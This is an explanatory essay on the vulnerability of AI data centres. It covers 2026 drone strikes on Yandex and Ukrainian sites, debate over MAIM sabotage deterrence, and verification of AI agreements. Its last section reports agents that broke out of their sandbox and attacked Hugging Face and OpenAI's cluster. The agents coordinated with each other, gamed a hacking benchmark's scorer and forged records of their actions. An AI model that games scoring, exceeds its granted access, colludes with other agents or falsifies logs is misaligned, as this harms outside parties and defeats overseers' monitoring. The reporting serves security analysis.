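Russian forces began attacking Ukrainian data centres in mid-September. Russia's defence ministry said the sites "process and transmit intelligence data for the Ukrainian Armed Forces", according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). The attacks interrupted television broadcasts and left some people in Kyiv without internet. Ukraine struck back in October, mainly at Yandex, which runs Russia's leading search engine along with taxi, payment, delivery and cloud services. The dates of the Russian strikes in the table come from Associated Press' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026).

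| Date | Site | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September | Datagroup, Kyiv | Damage to the site; services kept running from backup sites |
| 26 September | Cosmonova, Kyiv | Shutdown; several television channels lost their broadcasts |
| 8 October | Yandex, Sasovo | Shutdown; two supercomputers out of service |
| 9 October | Yandex, Kaluga | Several modules out of action |
| 11 October | Yandex, Vladimir | Shutdown; one supercomputer out of service |
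| 14 October | Sberbank, Balakovo | The bank confirmed the attack and reported no disruption |
| 18 October | VKontakte, St Petersburg | The company disclosed little about the damage |

*Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that connectivity on Yandex's network fell to about 70 per cent of normal after the first strike. Some Russians could not reach the money in their Yandex accounts, and people in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan could not order taxis or food. *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (Meduza, 2026) also mentions problems with services that people with diabetes use to monitor their blood sugar. Yandex had rehearsed losing one data centre, but it lost the use of all or part of three within four days.

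Yandex restored most of its key cloud services within days by shifting work to its other sites, but recovering data took longer. On 10 November, the company said it had recovered about 97 per cent of the affected cloud customers' data and that the rest was permanently lost. Customers who had switched on automated backups lost nothing, according to The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026). The sites hit in October held roughly 11 per cent of Russia's data centre capacity, and full repairs to buildings and equipment could take up to six months, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Several experts told Associated Press that repairs might take years.

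Ukraine limited its own losses by keeping critical data on servers in allied European countries. Russian law requires companies to store data in Russia, so all of Yandex's alternative sites were within reach of the same drones.

Some Russian commentators concluded from the lack of disruption at Sberbank that the state-controlled bank protects its data centres better than Yandex does. This is weak evidence, because there may have been little to disrupt at the Balakovo site. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the site as still under construction, and its supercomputer isn't due to start operating until 2027.

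Ukraine's aim is also open to dispute. Kyiv calls the strikes a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres. A Reuters story, carried by KSL as *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, describes them as an apparent attempt to hold back Russian AI. The three Yandex sites housed all of the company's supercomputers, and Sberbank is Yandex's main domestic rival in AI, which supports Reuters' reading. But the Yandex sites also supported much of daily life, and VKontakte is a social network, so slowing Russian AI may have been one of several aims.

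### Why the sites are vulnerable

In a Council on Foreign Relations article, Connor Martin attributes the vulnerability of data centres to their size, fixed locations and interdependent systems.

A larger area takes more equipment to defend, and data centres that train frontier models can be far larger than the historical average of about 100,000 square feet. The original plan for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi covered ten square miles, nearly 2,800 times that average, although much of a campus is the ground between buildings.

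The owner of a data centre can't move it when a threat appears, whereas an air force can move its aircraft, as the United States did in October when it relocated B-1 bombers from Britain. Most data centres stand above ground and are hard to conceal, and few places have enough electricity for a replacement.

An attack that cuts off a data centre's power, cooling or network connections can stop it working even if its servers survive. A partial outage disrupts training more than most cloud services, because the servers still running can keep serving some customers but can't simply carry on with part of a training run.

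Owners have mostly prepared for dangers other than air attack. Chan notes that the guards, fences and cameras at Amazon's sites are meant to keep out intruders and would not stop a missile. Air defences could help, but they are scarce. Nick Reiners of the consultancy Eurasia Group told Associated Press that Russia doesn't have enough of them to cover such a large country, and Ukraine is short of American interceptors because the war with Iran has depleted the stock. Data centres therefore compete with cities, power stations and military bases for the same protection. Russia has put some of the burden on owners. Under a decree from August, the state can take over the running of poorly protected facilities.

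### What the strikes show about frontier training

No strike in 2026 is known to have interrupted the training of a frontier model. The Amazon sites and most of the Ukrainian and Russian ones served ordinary cloud customers, though two of the Yandex sites also trained AI. Yandex's largest data centre, at Kaluga, has a design capacity of 63 megawatts, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026). That is about one-fifteenth of the 946 megawatts that Epoch AI estimated for Colossus 2 in August.

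The Council on Foreign Relations expects the strikes to have minimal effect on the global AI race because Russia was already far behind. A university close to the Kremlin puts the gap at three to five years. Sberbank puts it at no more than nine months, but it has an interest in making its own models look competitive. Either way, the small expected effect reflects Russia's position in AI and doesn't show that data centres withstand attack well. Similar damage to a leading company's main cluster could matter much more.

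The loss looks serious for Russia itself. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) reports that all three Yandex supercomputers are out of service indefinitely. Four specialists were convinced that the company's computing capacity had suffered badly, but when Reuters reported on the strikes in mid-October, Yandex had not said whether the supercomputers were damaged. The machines use Nvidia A100 chips, a model from 2020, and even these are hard for Russia to replace because sanctions force Russian buyers to import such equipment indirectly and at high cost. An American company could order new chips openly, though it would have to compete with other buyers for them.

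Yandex customers who had backups kept their data, and an AI company can protect a training run in the same way by sending checkpoints to a distant site. Finding somewhere to continue the run would be harder. Yandex could divide its cloud work among its remaining servers, but a frontier training run would need another large cluster. A developer with several large clusters might free one by cutting back its service to customers, while a developer with only one would have to wait or rent another.

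The strikes are weaker evidence of whether anyone would attack a frontier cluster in the United States or China. All of them took place in wars that had already begun, and bombing either country would risk a war with a nuclear power. Whether a state might take that risk to stop a rival from building superintelligence is a separate question. Data centres have become wartime targets for more ordinary reasons, such as retaliation, economic pressure and their use by armed forces. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at King's College London whom Kahn interviewed, expects attacks on them to increase if they become hubs for military information. A frontier cluster that serves an army could therefore be attacked even if nobody involved believes in superintelligence.

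### One large site or several

A company can limit the damage from a single strike by dividing its chips among several sites. Suppose an attacker strikes every site once, and each strike has an independent 20 per cent chance of destroying its target. The table compares one large site with five that each hold a fifth of the chips.

| | One site | Five sites |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing at least one site | 20% | 67% (1 − 0.8^5) |
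| Chance of losing everything | 20% | 0.03% (0.2^5) |
| Average share of chips lost | 20% | 20% |

The average loss is the same, but the company with five sites almost certainly keeps some of its chips. If the attacker can manage only one strike, that company's average loss falls to 4 per cent (20 per cent of one-fifth).

These figures assume that each of the five sites is as well defended as a single site would be. If the owner has to divide a fixed number of interceptors among them, each strike is more likely to succeed. If the chance of success rose from 20 to 40 per cent, an attacker who struck all five sites would destroy 40 per cent of the chips on average, instead of 20 per cent. Splitting a cluster therefore works best when the attacker has few weapons, or when the sites are too far apart for the attacker to reach them all.

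Each of Amazon's regions in the Gulf contains at least three separate groups of data centres, all within 100 kilometres of one another so that data can travel between them quickly. That distance helps protect against a fire or a local power cut, but may give little protection in a war. Chan quotes Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, as saying that losing one centre usually matters little, but losing several could leave too little capacity for the work.

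During training, the sites have to exchange gradients. If a run can't continue without all five sites, splitting the cluster raises the chance of interruption from 20 to 67 per cent. If the software can drop a lost site and carry on with the other four, the rest of the run takes about 1.25 times as long. The links between sites are also exposed, and losing one could halt the exchange without damaging any chips, although repairing a cable should be much quicker than rebuilding a data centre.

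### Stargate UAE and the debate over building abroad

The Gulf strikes have already affected one of the largest AI projects outside the United States. In 2025, the American and Emirati governments announced a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, led by the Emirati company G42. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle and other American partners for $30 billion. In April, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target in a video.

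The UAE is revising the plan, six people told Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Four of them said the single campus would probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials are also considering air defences, stronger concrete, more backup power and cooling, and putting some facilities underground. Reuters could not establish how close they were to a decision or what the changes would cost. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that the details were under continuous review.

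The first phase has gone ahead. In December, Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported that G42's data centre company had completed two buildings, which will provide the first 200 megawatts. According to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, OpenAI signed further agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and government use of AI, and Gulf funds are reportedly discussing a share in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. The attacks appear to have had much more effect on how the Emiratis want to build than on whether American companies want to be there.

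Supporters of building in the Gulf point to its cheap energy, plentiful money and convenient location between continents. In the United States, companies struggle to find enough power and may face local opposition. The UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for access to Nvidia's chips and other American technology. Supporters argue that if American companies pulled out, they would weaken this deal, and China might gain a wealthy partner.

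Location is one argument against building data centres in the Middle East. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the region to remain risky long after the war ends and notes that insurance costs have risen. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy under President Biden, suggested that building more there might require missile defences at the data centres themselves. The cost of these defences would use up part of the savings on energy. A foreign government would also have unusual influence over the building that held an American company's model weights, because Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser.

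Whether a location is worth the risk of attack depends on what the site is for. Customers benefit from nearby servers, and Amazon's experience suggests that most customers can move elsewhere after an attack. A training run gains nothing from being close to customers and is harder to move. A company could therefore serve its Gulf customers from Abu Dhabi and train its most capable models at home, if it could get enough electricity there. That would reduce its potential losses in an air strike, but it would still need a full copy of the weights in Abu Dhabi for every model it ran there.

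## Deterrence by threatened sabotage between states

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state might sabotage a rival's data centres even in peacetime to stop it from building superintelligence, and that the threat of such sabotage could help keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), in which nuclear powers do not attack each other because the victim could destroy the attacker in return.

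In their view, a state that built superintelligence would endanger its rivals whether or not it kept control of the technology. A promise to use it peacefully would not help much, because nobody could enforce the promise afterwards and it would be worthless if the state lost control.

They therefore expect rivals to respond in steps, starting with espionage and moving to covert sabotage of training runs, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the other side a chance to stop.

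Hendrycks and his co-authors think states would behave this way by default, and they want governments to make the process more predictable. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) summarises the measures, under which states would explain which AI projects might provoke which response and keep discussing those limits. They would also avoid fortifying AI sites in ways a rival could see as a serious escalation, and let one another verify what their projects were doing. The arrangement would only have to last some years, until states could replace it with something easier to verify.

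### Prevention instead of retaliation

Nuclear deterrence works by making a first strike unattractive. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this as a formula. An attacker gains V if it destroys the other side's arsenal before that side can respond, which happens with probability π. Otherwise it suffers damage D, and the attack itself costs I. Striking first pays only if

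V > (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

Suppose that D is 1,000 and I is 10. If a first strike has a 90 per cent chance of success, it is worthwhile for any prize above about 122. If the victim hides its missiles well enough to cut that chance to 10 per cent, the prize has to exceed 9,100, so both sides can wait rather than strike first.

In the paper's model of a race to human-level AI, waiting is unsafe because the loser has no means left to retaliate and shares the damage if the winner loses control. This result assumes the winner dominates completely, which is the least supported premise in the case for concentrated computing power.

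MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. Michael Mazarr, who wrote an earlier critique with his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this reverses the logic of MAD. He points out that the nuclear peace rested on neither side being able to gain from a first strike, whereas MAIM would make striking first the official policy.

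In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made mutual assured destruction effective. For instance, a nuclear attack is unmistakable, its origin is clear, and the victim's response is very likely to succeed. By contrast, they find that AI projects are hard to observe, attacks on them are hard to trace, and sabotage may fail.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, so the victim need not know who attacked it. A developer that expects sabotage has a reason to hesitate, whoever carries it out. This answers the objection about tracing attacks, but a state relying on prevention still has to detect the project in time and stop it reliably. They also compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is imperfect because Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, whereas the United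 States and China both have them.

### Delaney's three claims

The argument becomes easier to test once it is divided up. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, assumes that the United States is ahead and China is the rival, and gives his own rough probability for each of three claims:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 per cent).
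2. If so, China will attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
3. If both are true, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

The chance that all three hold is

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%

Raising each estimate by ten percentage points gives 39 per cent, and lowering each by ten gives 15 per cent. Delaney's original estimates also imply a 17 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China does serious damage and the United States does not back down. On these estimates, MAIM is only somewhat more likely to work than to lead to that confrontation.

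### What China would expect to lose

The first claim depends more on whether China believes superintelligence would be decisive than on whether it would be. Patell and Guest (2026) note in *Demonstrating Restraint* that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, as a sign of American state power, although a private company had built it.

According to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts do not currently see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching for China. They expect a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Delaney writes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

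Hendrycks and Khoja answer that security agencies need little persuading. Their job includes spying on a rival's technology and preparing to disrupt it even when the stakes are low, and Chinese analysts are presumably as alert to these arguments as American ones. This is convincing for espionage and preparation, but political leaders would have to order an attack. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they lack concrete evidence of it.

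The critics also doubt that one country would get far enough ahead. In April 2025, Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States, and they thought it could stay close by stealing models. Delaney writes that dozens of Chinese warheads might survive even if an AI-designed attack disabled most of China's nuclear missiles. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly through many small steps, so there would be no single moment when one country could impose its will.

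Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a lead of a few months could become overwhelming during an intelligence recursion, in which AI does AI research without humans. METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic makes this more plausible than it was in 2025, though there is still little sign that the gains will compound. The recursion's speed would also have to fall within a certain range because, as Delaney points out, China might not notice a very fast one in time, and a very slow one might never give the United States a decisive lead.

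### When sabotage would pay

If China did expect to be dominated, it would still have to decide whether an attack was worth the risk. As an illustration, sabotage pays if

p × q × L > C

Sabotage is worthwhile for China if pqL > C, where p is the chance that the American project brings dominance, q is the chance that sabotage stops the project, L is China's loss if it is dominated, and C is the loss from escalation. If p is 0.2, L is 100 and C is 5, sabotage is worthwhile only when q is above 0.25. For example, pqL is 10 when q is 0.5, but only 4 when q is 0.2.

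Harsher attacks are more likely to work but also more likely to start a war. The table uses invented values of q and C for three kinds of attack, with L still at 100.

| Attack | q | C | p × q × L if p = 0.2 | p × q × L if p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 0.1 | 1 | 2 (pays) | 9 (pays) |
| Covert physical sabotage | 0.2 | 5 | 4 (does not pay) | 18 (pays) |
| Missile strikes | 0.6 | 50 | 12 (does not pay) | 54 (barely pays) |

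With these numbers, China would start with cyberattacks. Missile strikes would be worthwhile only if it were almost sure that dominance was coming, and even then covert sabotage would leave it better off (13 against 4). Rendall and colleagues reach a similar view without using numbers, finding it hard to imagine either country going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research. They think the danger would grow if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself, and note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

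China would have to estimate p from outside. *AI Frontiers' Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, by Jason Ross Arnold, warns that a state could miss a real advance, or mistake normal activity for a threat and attack. In the example with q at 0.5, sabotage is worthwhile only if p is above 0.1, so an agency that mistook a 5 per cent chance for 20 per cent would start a needless confrontation. Such mistakes are easy to make, since even METR's staff, working with Anthropic's internal data, could measure the company's speed-up only roughly. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared that rivals anxiously watching each other would create "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

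Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but argue that any race to superintelligence creates it, with or without MAIM, and that MAIM at least offers inspections as a remedy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers have proposed an international halt to dangerous AI advances, calls this circular in *Refining MAIM* (2025). It argues that a state needs a credible threat to obtain inspections but cannot make one until it can see what it is responding to. Hendrycks and Khoja's best answer is that states can begin with mild sabotage to signal their concern. That would limit the damage from a mistake if the target understood the signal and did not take it for the start of something worse.

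A red line for AI research is harder to define than one for a missile launch, which is a distinct event, because research becomes automated gradually. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at recursion, as distinct from research in which AI only assists people. Wildeford and Delaney object that a state could approach this line through many small steps, none of which would justify an attack. Recent events support this objection. Anthropic declared in November that it had met its own threshold for accelerated progress, but neither it nor Google DeepMind had fully automated its research by then, and it is hard to say which further step would count as full automation.

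MIRI also considers the line too late, because a recursion might go too fast for rivals to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years for this. They add that vague threats can deter, and give the example of American generals, who have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. But a vague threat against training a model would be easier to misunderstand, because governments regard training as ordinary business, whereas they already regard a cyberattack on a power grid as hostile.

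The more sites a developer can use, the lower q becomes. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr doubted that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. MIRI points out that a developer can recover from a corrupted training run by returning to an earlier checkpoint. Even Stuxnet, the malware that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In two tabletop exercises described by MIRI, sabotage often slowed the American and Chinese projects, but MIRI had not yet seen it halt AI development. The exercises are weak evidence because their designers had to decide how well sabotage worked.

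Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily. They also think that security at most laboratories is lax and that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. The strikes on Yandex support their view that large sites are vulnerable. However, Yandex had few sites, and a leading American developer might move its work elsewhere, especially if distributed training proves practical for frontier models.

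Sabotage that only delays a project is also worth less than the condition suggests, because China would avoid the loss L only if it used the extra time to catch up or negotiate. Hendrycks and Khoja think a delay is still valuable, partly because the target would have to spend money on protection instead of research.

**Escalation.** The remaining term, C, may be very large. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Missile strikes would be even more dangerous. According to Delaney, China does not seem able to launch a conventional long-range strike that the United States could recognise as non-nuclear before it landed.

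Hendrycks and Khoja regard a bid for total dominance as aggression and sabotaging it as self-defence. They expect other governments to come round to this view, just as they came to accept mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. But a government might accept the principle and still deny that its own project was a bid for dominance. Estimates of the danger of preventive conflict vary widely. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end, and Zachary Burdette and colleagues at the low end.

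### Whether the United States would back down

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr questioned Delaney's third claim, arguing that a country loses its programme whether it stops work itself or a rival destroys it. If sabotage has a 50 per cent chance of success, the United States has a 50 per cent chance of reaching superintelligence if it carries on and none if it stops. They also warned that a side that reached superintelligence before being hit could block the other's attack, which would give both sides a reason to hurry.

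Hendrycks and Khoja reply that rivals would threaten the most dangerous methods, above all recursion, so a developer that gave those up could keep the rest of its programme. This is a good answer if rivals can tell the dangerous methods from the rest, which again depends on how much they can see.

MIRI doubts that the threat of delay would deter a state that hopes to dominate the world or fears that its rival will. A stronger threat would have to include punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, and would be much more dangerous. MIRI concedes that risk-averse leaders might still hesitate if they expected to lose an enormous investment.

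Domestic politics could make the United States more or less willing to slow AI development under Chinese pressure. Delaney thinks the American public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China. A president could also present a slowdown as a response to America's own safety concerns. But China would have to slow its own work too, because an attacker that kept racing would probably provoke retaliation. Other leaders might see any concession as weakness, or assume that China was bluffing, since many of its past "final warnings" were not followed by action.

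Supporters of MAIM have to accept weaker security. Delaney argues that they should not want developers to reach security level 5, because rivals could then neither watch a project nor disrupt it with cyberattacks, and might turn to missiles. He suggests that supporters should also want data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people. Accepting weaker security conflicts with the standard that Thiergart and colleagues designed to keep out the most capable states. A flaw that lets Chinese intelligence observe a cluster might also let China or someone else steal the model weights.

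Several proposals from 2026 would reduce the temptation to attack without threatening sabotage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack and to prepare countermeasures against AI-enabled weapons. Mazarr would add formal American and Chinese commitments not to attack each other's AI programmes. Both strategies would lower q and therefore the expected gain from sabotage.

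To reduce L, the loss that China fears, Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could commit itself not to threaten other countries' survival, for example by writing respect for their sovereignty into the instructions that govern its AI systems. They acknowledge that the United States might face serious consequences for breaking this promise today but almost none once it was overwhelmingly powerful, and that later leaders might have different aims. But China would not need complete reassurance. In the example with p at 0.2, q at 0.5 and C at 5, reducing L from 100 to below 50 would be enough. Even a promise that was certain to be kept would not protect against a superintelligence that escaped American control.

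### Using large sites to verify an agreement

The concentration of frontier training makes it vulnerable to sabotage, but could also help states check whether a rival is keeping an agreement to limit AI. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 85 megawatts if it were as efficient as Colossus 2, or about 210 megawatts if it used the mix of Huawei chips that Cottier and Bye describe at Horinger. Few buildings use that much electricity, and those that do have cooling equipment that is visible from space.

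Verification matters most if each country prefers to pause as long as the other does too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose to race or pause. It discusses Katzke and Futerman's earlier argument that the race is a trust dilemma because war and loss of control threaten both sides. In the more familiar prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, regardless of what the other does.

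Suppose a country values a joint pause at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 1, and pausing alone at 0. If t is the chance that the other country pauses, the expected results are:

pausing: 4t

racing: 3t + 1 × (1 − t) = 1 + 2t

Pausing is better if t is above 0.5. Inspections could raise a country's confidence past that point even if the two governments still disliked each other. Inspections would not help if racing alone were worth 5, because racing would then be better at every value of t.

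Inspectors would need to know how many advanced chips exist, where they are, and what they are doing. New chips are the easiest to count, since only a few factories can make them. MIRI therefore suggests drawing the red line at chip production or the concentration of computing power, both of which are easier to observe than a model's abilities. To locate existing chips, Hendrycks and Khoja point to technical checks and AI-assisted data centre inspections.

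Finding the remaining chips would be harder. The sites that Epoch AI had mapped by March 2026 held only about a quarter of global capacity. Outside estimates of known sites can also be imprecise, as Cottier and Bye's wide range for Horinger shows. Inspectors could narrow such estimates by visiting, but only for sites they knew about.

Establishing what a cluster is doing is harder still. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose halting dangerous advances while keeping current, safe applications available. Many data centres would therefore stay open, and inspectors would have to distinguish permitted from forbidden work on the same machines. Limiting training runs would not be enough, because thousands of AI systems could do research on chips that supposedly served customers. Inspectors who looked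 closely enough to rule this out might learn trade secrets or gain access to the model weights.

The size of cluster that matters would also shrink. If better methods keep cutting the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 3.2 a year, a training run that needs all 1,475,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 today would need about 45,000 in three years:

1,475,000 ÷ 3.2³ ≈ 45,000

That is little more than half of Horinger's estimated capacity. An agreement could lower its limit each year, which would bring many more sites under inspection, or it could restrict research into better methods. Research restrictions would be very difficult to enforce, because researchers can carry new ideas in their heads.

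States would also need a way to respond to cheating. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary rivals would not accept a halt without one, and they see MAIM as a route to an enforceable agreement. MIRI cites a 2023 proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a data centre that violated the moratorium. An agreement could therefore keep the threat of sabotage but tie it to a breach that inspectors could measure, such as an undeclared cluster.

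Relying on concentration in this way conflicts with proposals to make AI infrastructure more resilient. Mazarr wants the United States to hide and disperse parts of its AI infrastructure so that a first strike cannot destroy it, but this would also make a secret project harder to find. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggests that states could instead agree to keep their computing power in large, visible sites even after technology allows them to disperse it.

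## The AI system as an adversary inside the cluster

When a security team finds hostile code on a server, it assumes that a person wrote the code for a purpose. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by running code and using other programs, weaken that assumption. Developers train agents by rewarding results, and an agent may learn to get those results in ways its developers never intended. The intruder in a cluster could then be an agent that the cluster exists to train or test, and that already has permission to run there.

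Some misbehaving agents fit a conventional threat model. If an outsider hijacks an agent with instructions hidden in a document, the outsider is the attacker. If an agent deletes the wrong file by mistake, engineers can treat it as a fault. An agent that competently pursues a goal nobody gave it is harder to fit into such a model, because there is no human attacker to identify or deter.

Guo and Tomlinson, whose draft for NIST already counts autonomous agents as insiders, recommend zero trust. Under this approach, defenders assume that somebody will break in, so every user, device, application and workflow has to keep proving that its actions are authorized. This limits how far an agent can get from one compromised machine, but it helps less when the agent misuses access it has been granted. Guo and Tomlinson also want a person to approve critical actions. Their example, the accidental release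 of the wrong model, involves a single decision, but nobody could approve every step that thousands of agents take over several days.

Developers cannot deny agents all access, because a model learning to write software has to run code. They usually run this code in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to keep the model's actions from affecting anything else. Companies that use agents to speed up their own AI research also have to give those agents access to research code and chips.

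### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

The most detailed public case began during training. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in May and June OpenAI started training several research models that it did not plan to release. It meant most of the agents to work alone and gave many of them no internet access. On 12 May, one agent left a note on a shared internal service asking others for a missing file. Two weeks later an agent reached the internet, and on 26 June agents gained administrator access to the internal service. By 4 July they were using it so heavily that it failed. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the agents' messages, and OpenAI resumed its tests.

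Staff had missed several warnings by then. One team saw the messages and the internet access in late May, but the managers who handled the July outage did not know about the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June.

The tests that followed used ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into software through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI wanted to know what its models could do, so it left out many of the safeguards it applies when customers use them. There were 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved, and some tasks were impossible because the specified flaw did not lead to the flag.

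Outside investigators later reconstructed the agents' behaviour from their messages and from records of about 1,300 runs. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 then took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, which runs the model-sharing site. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

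The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also got into other parties' systems, including those of a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs. Many of the agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

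Between 13 and 19 July, agents turned to OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster that supported its virtual computers. Staff discovered the activity only after a security alert on 19 July. OpenAI reported no effect on customers' data or its products, and did not mention any agent copying model weights or altering a training run. However, a thief or saboteur would want this kind of access. The evidence for this last stage comes from OpenAI alone, because the outside investigators were assigned to cover events only up to 13 July.

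OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It locked away the research model and delayed its frontier training runs. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) was still on hold in late August. The agents had therefore disrupted frontier training, which no air strike in 2026 appears to have done.

### The apparent motive

The agents seem to have been trying to get a good score. Within hours of making contact, they worked out how to produce the correct flags without solving the tasks. But some had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained a flag. They started several projects to fool it, and Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have received full marks days earlier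 by submitting the flags they already had.

"Motive" here describes what the agents wrote in their chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, and how they then behaved. The word does not settle whether they wanted anything the way a person does.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that might help others. Of the 533 agents active on the main message board when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in, although they recognised that it was outside their assignment. One agent hesitated because it had no permission to attack an outside company, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

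The agents also experimented with falsifying the records of their actions. The investigators found faked entries in at least 96 of the runs they examined, about 7 per cent. All of these were small trials, and in the cases they read, the agents' reasoning was about deceiving the scoring program, not people. This finding is less certain than the count of agents or messages, because a successful forgery would be hard to find. The three investigators also had far too much material to read in six days at OpenAI's offices, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. They noticed no lies in its work but were not confident they would have caught them.

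### A harder test in December

In the July incident, agents broke into systems without being asked. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has since measured how well newer models can do so when told to. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network. It has stronger security than earlier networks of this kind and lacks the planned route they contained for the attacker to find. Its design also went through a security review, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Both Astra models, which OpenAI developed after the ones in the July incident, took over the network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never took it over.

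Progress since the spring has been fast. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a smaller, weakly defended AISI network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. This is strong evidence that its success rate is high under the test's conditions, but not that it is perfect. A model that succeeded 78 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding 12 times in a row (0.78^12).

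The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and no security team was defending the network. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access than intended. AISI has said that its simulations do not penalise a model for setting off alerts, so a model has little reason to avoid detection. A cluster with an active security team would be harder to take over, but the test does not measure how much harder.

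Even so, GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used only about $50 of computing time, which is within the budget of OC1, the amateurs at the bottom of RAND's scale.

The Astra models still have limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the challenges rated hard, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category.

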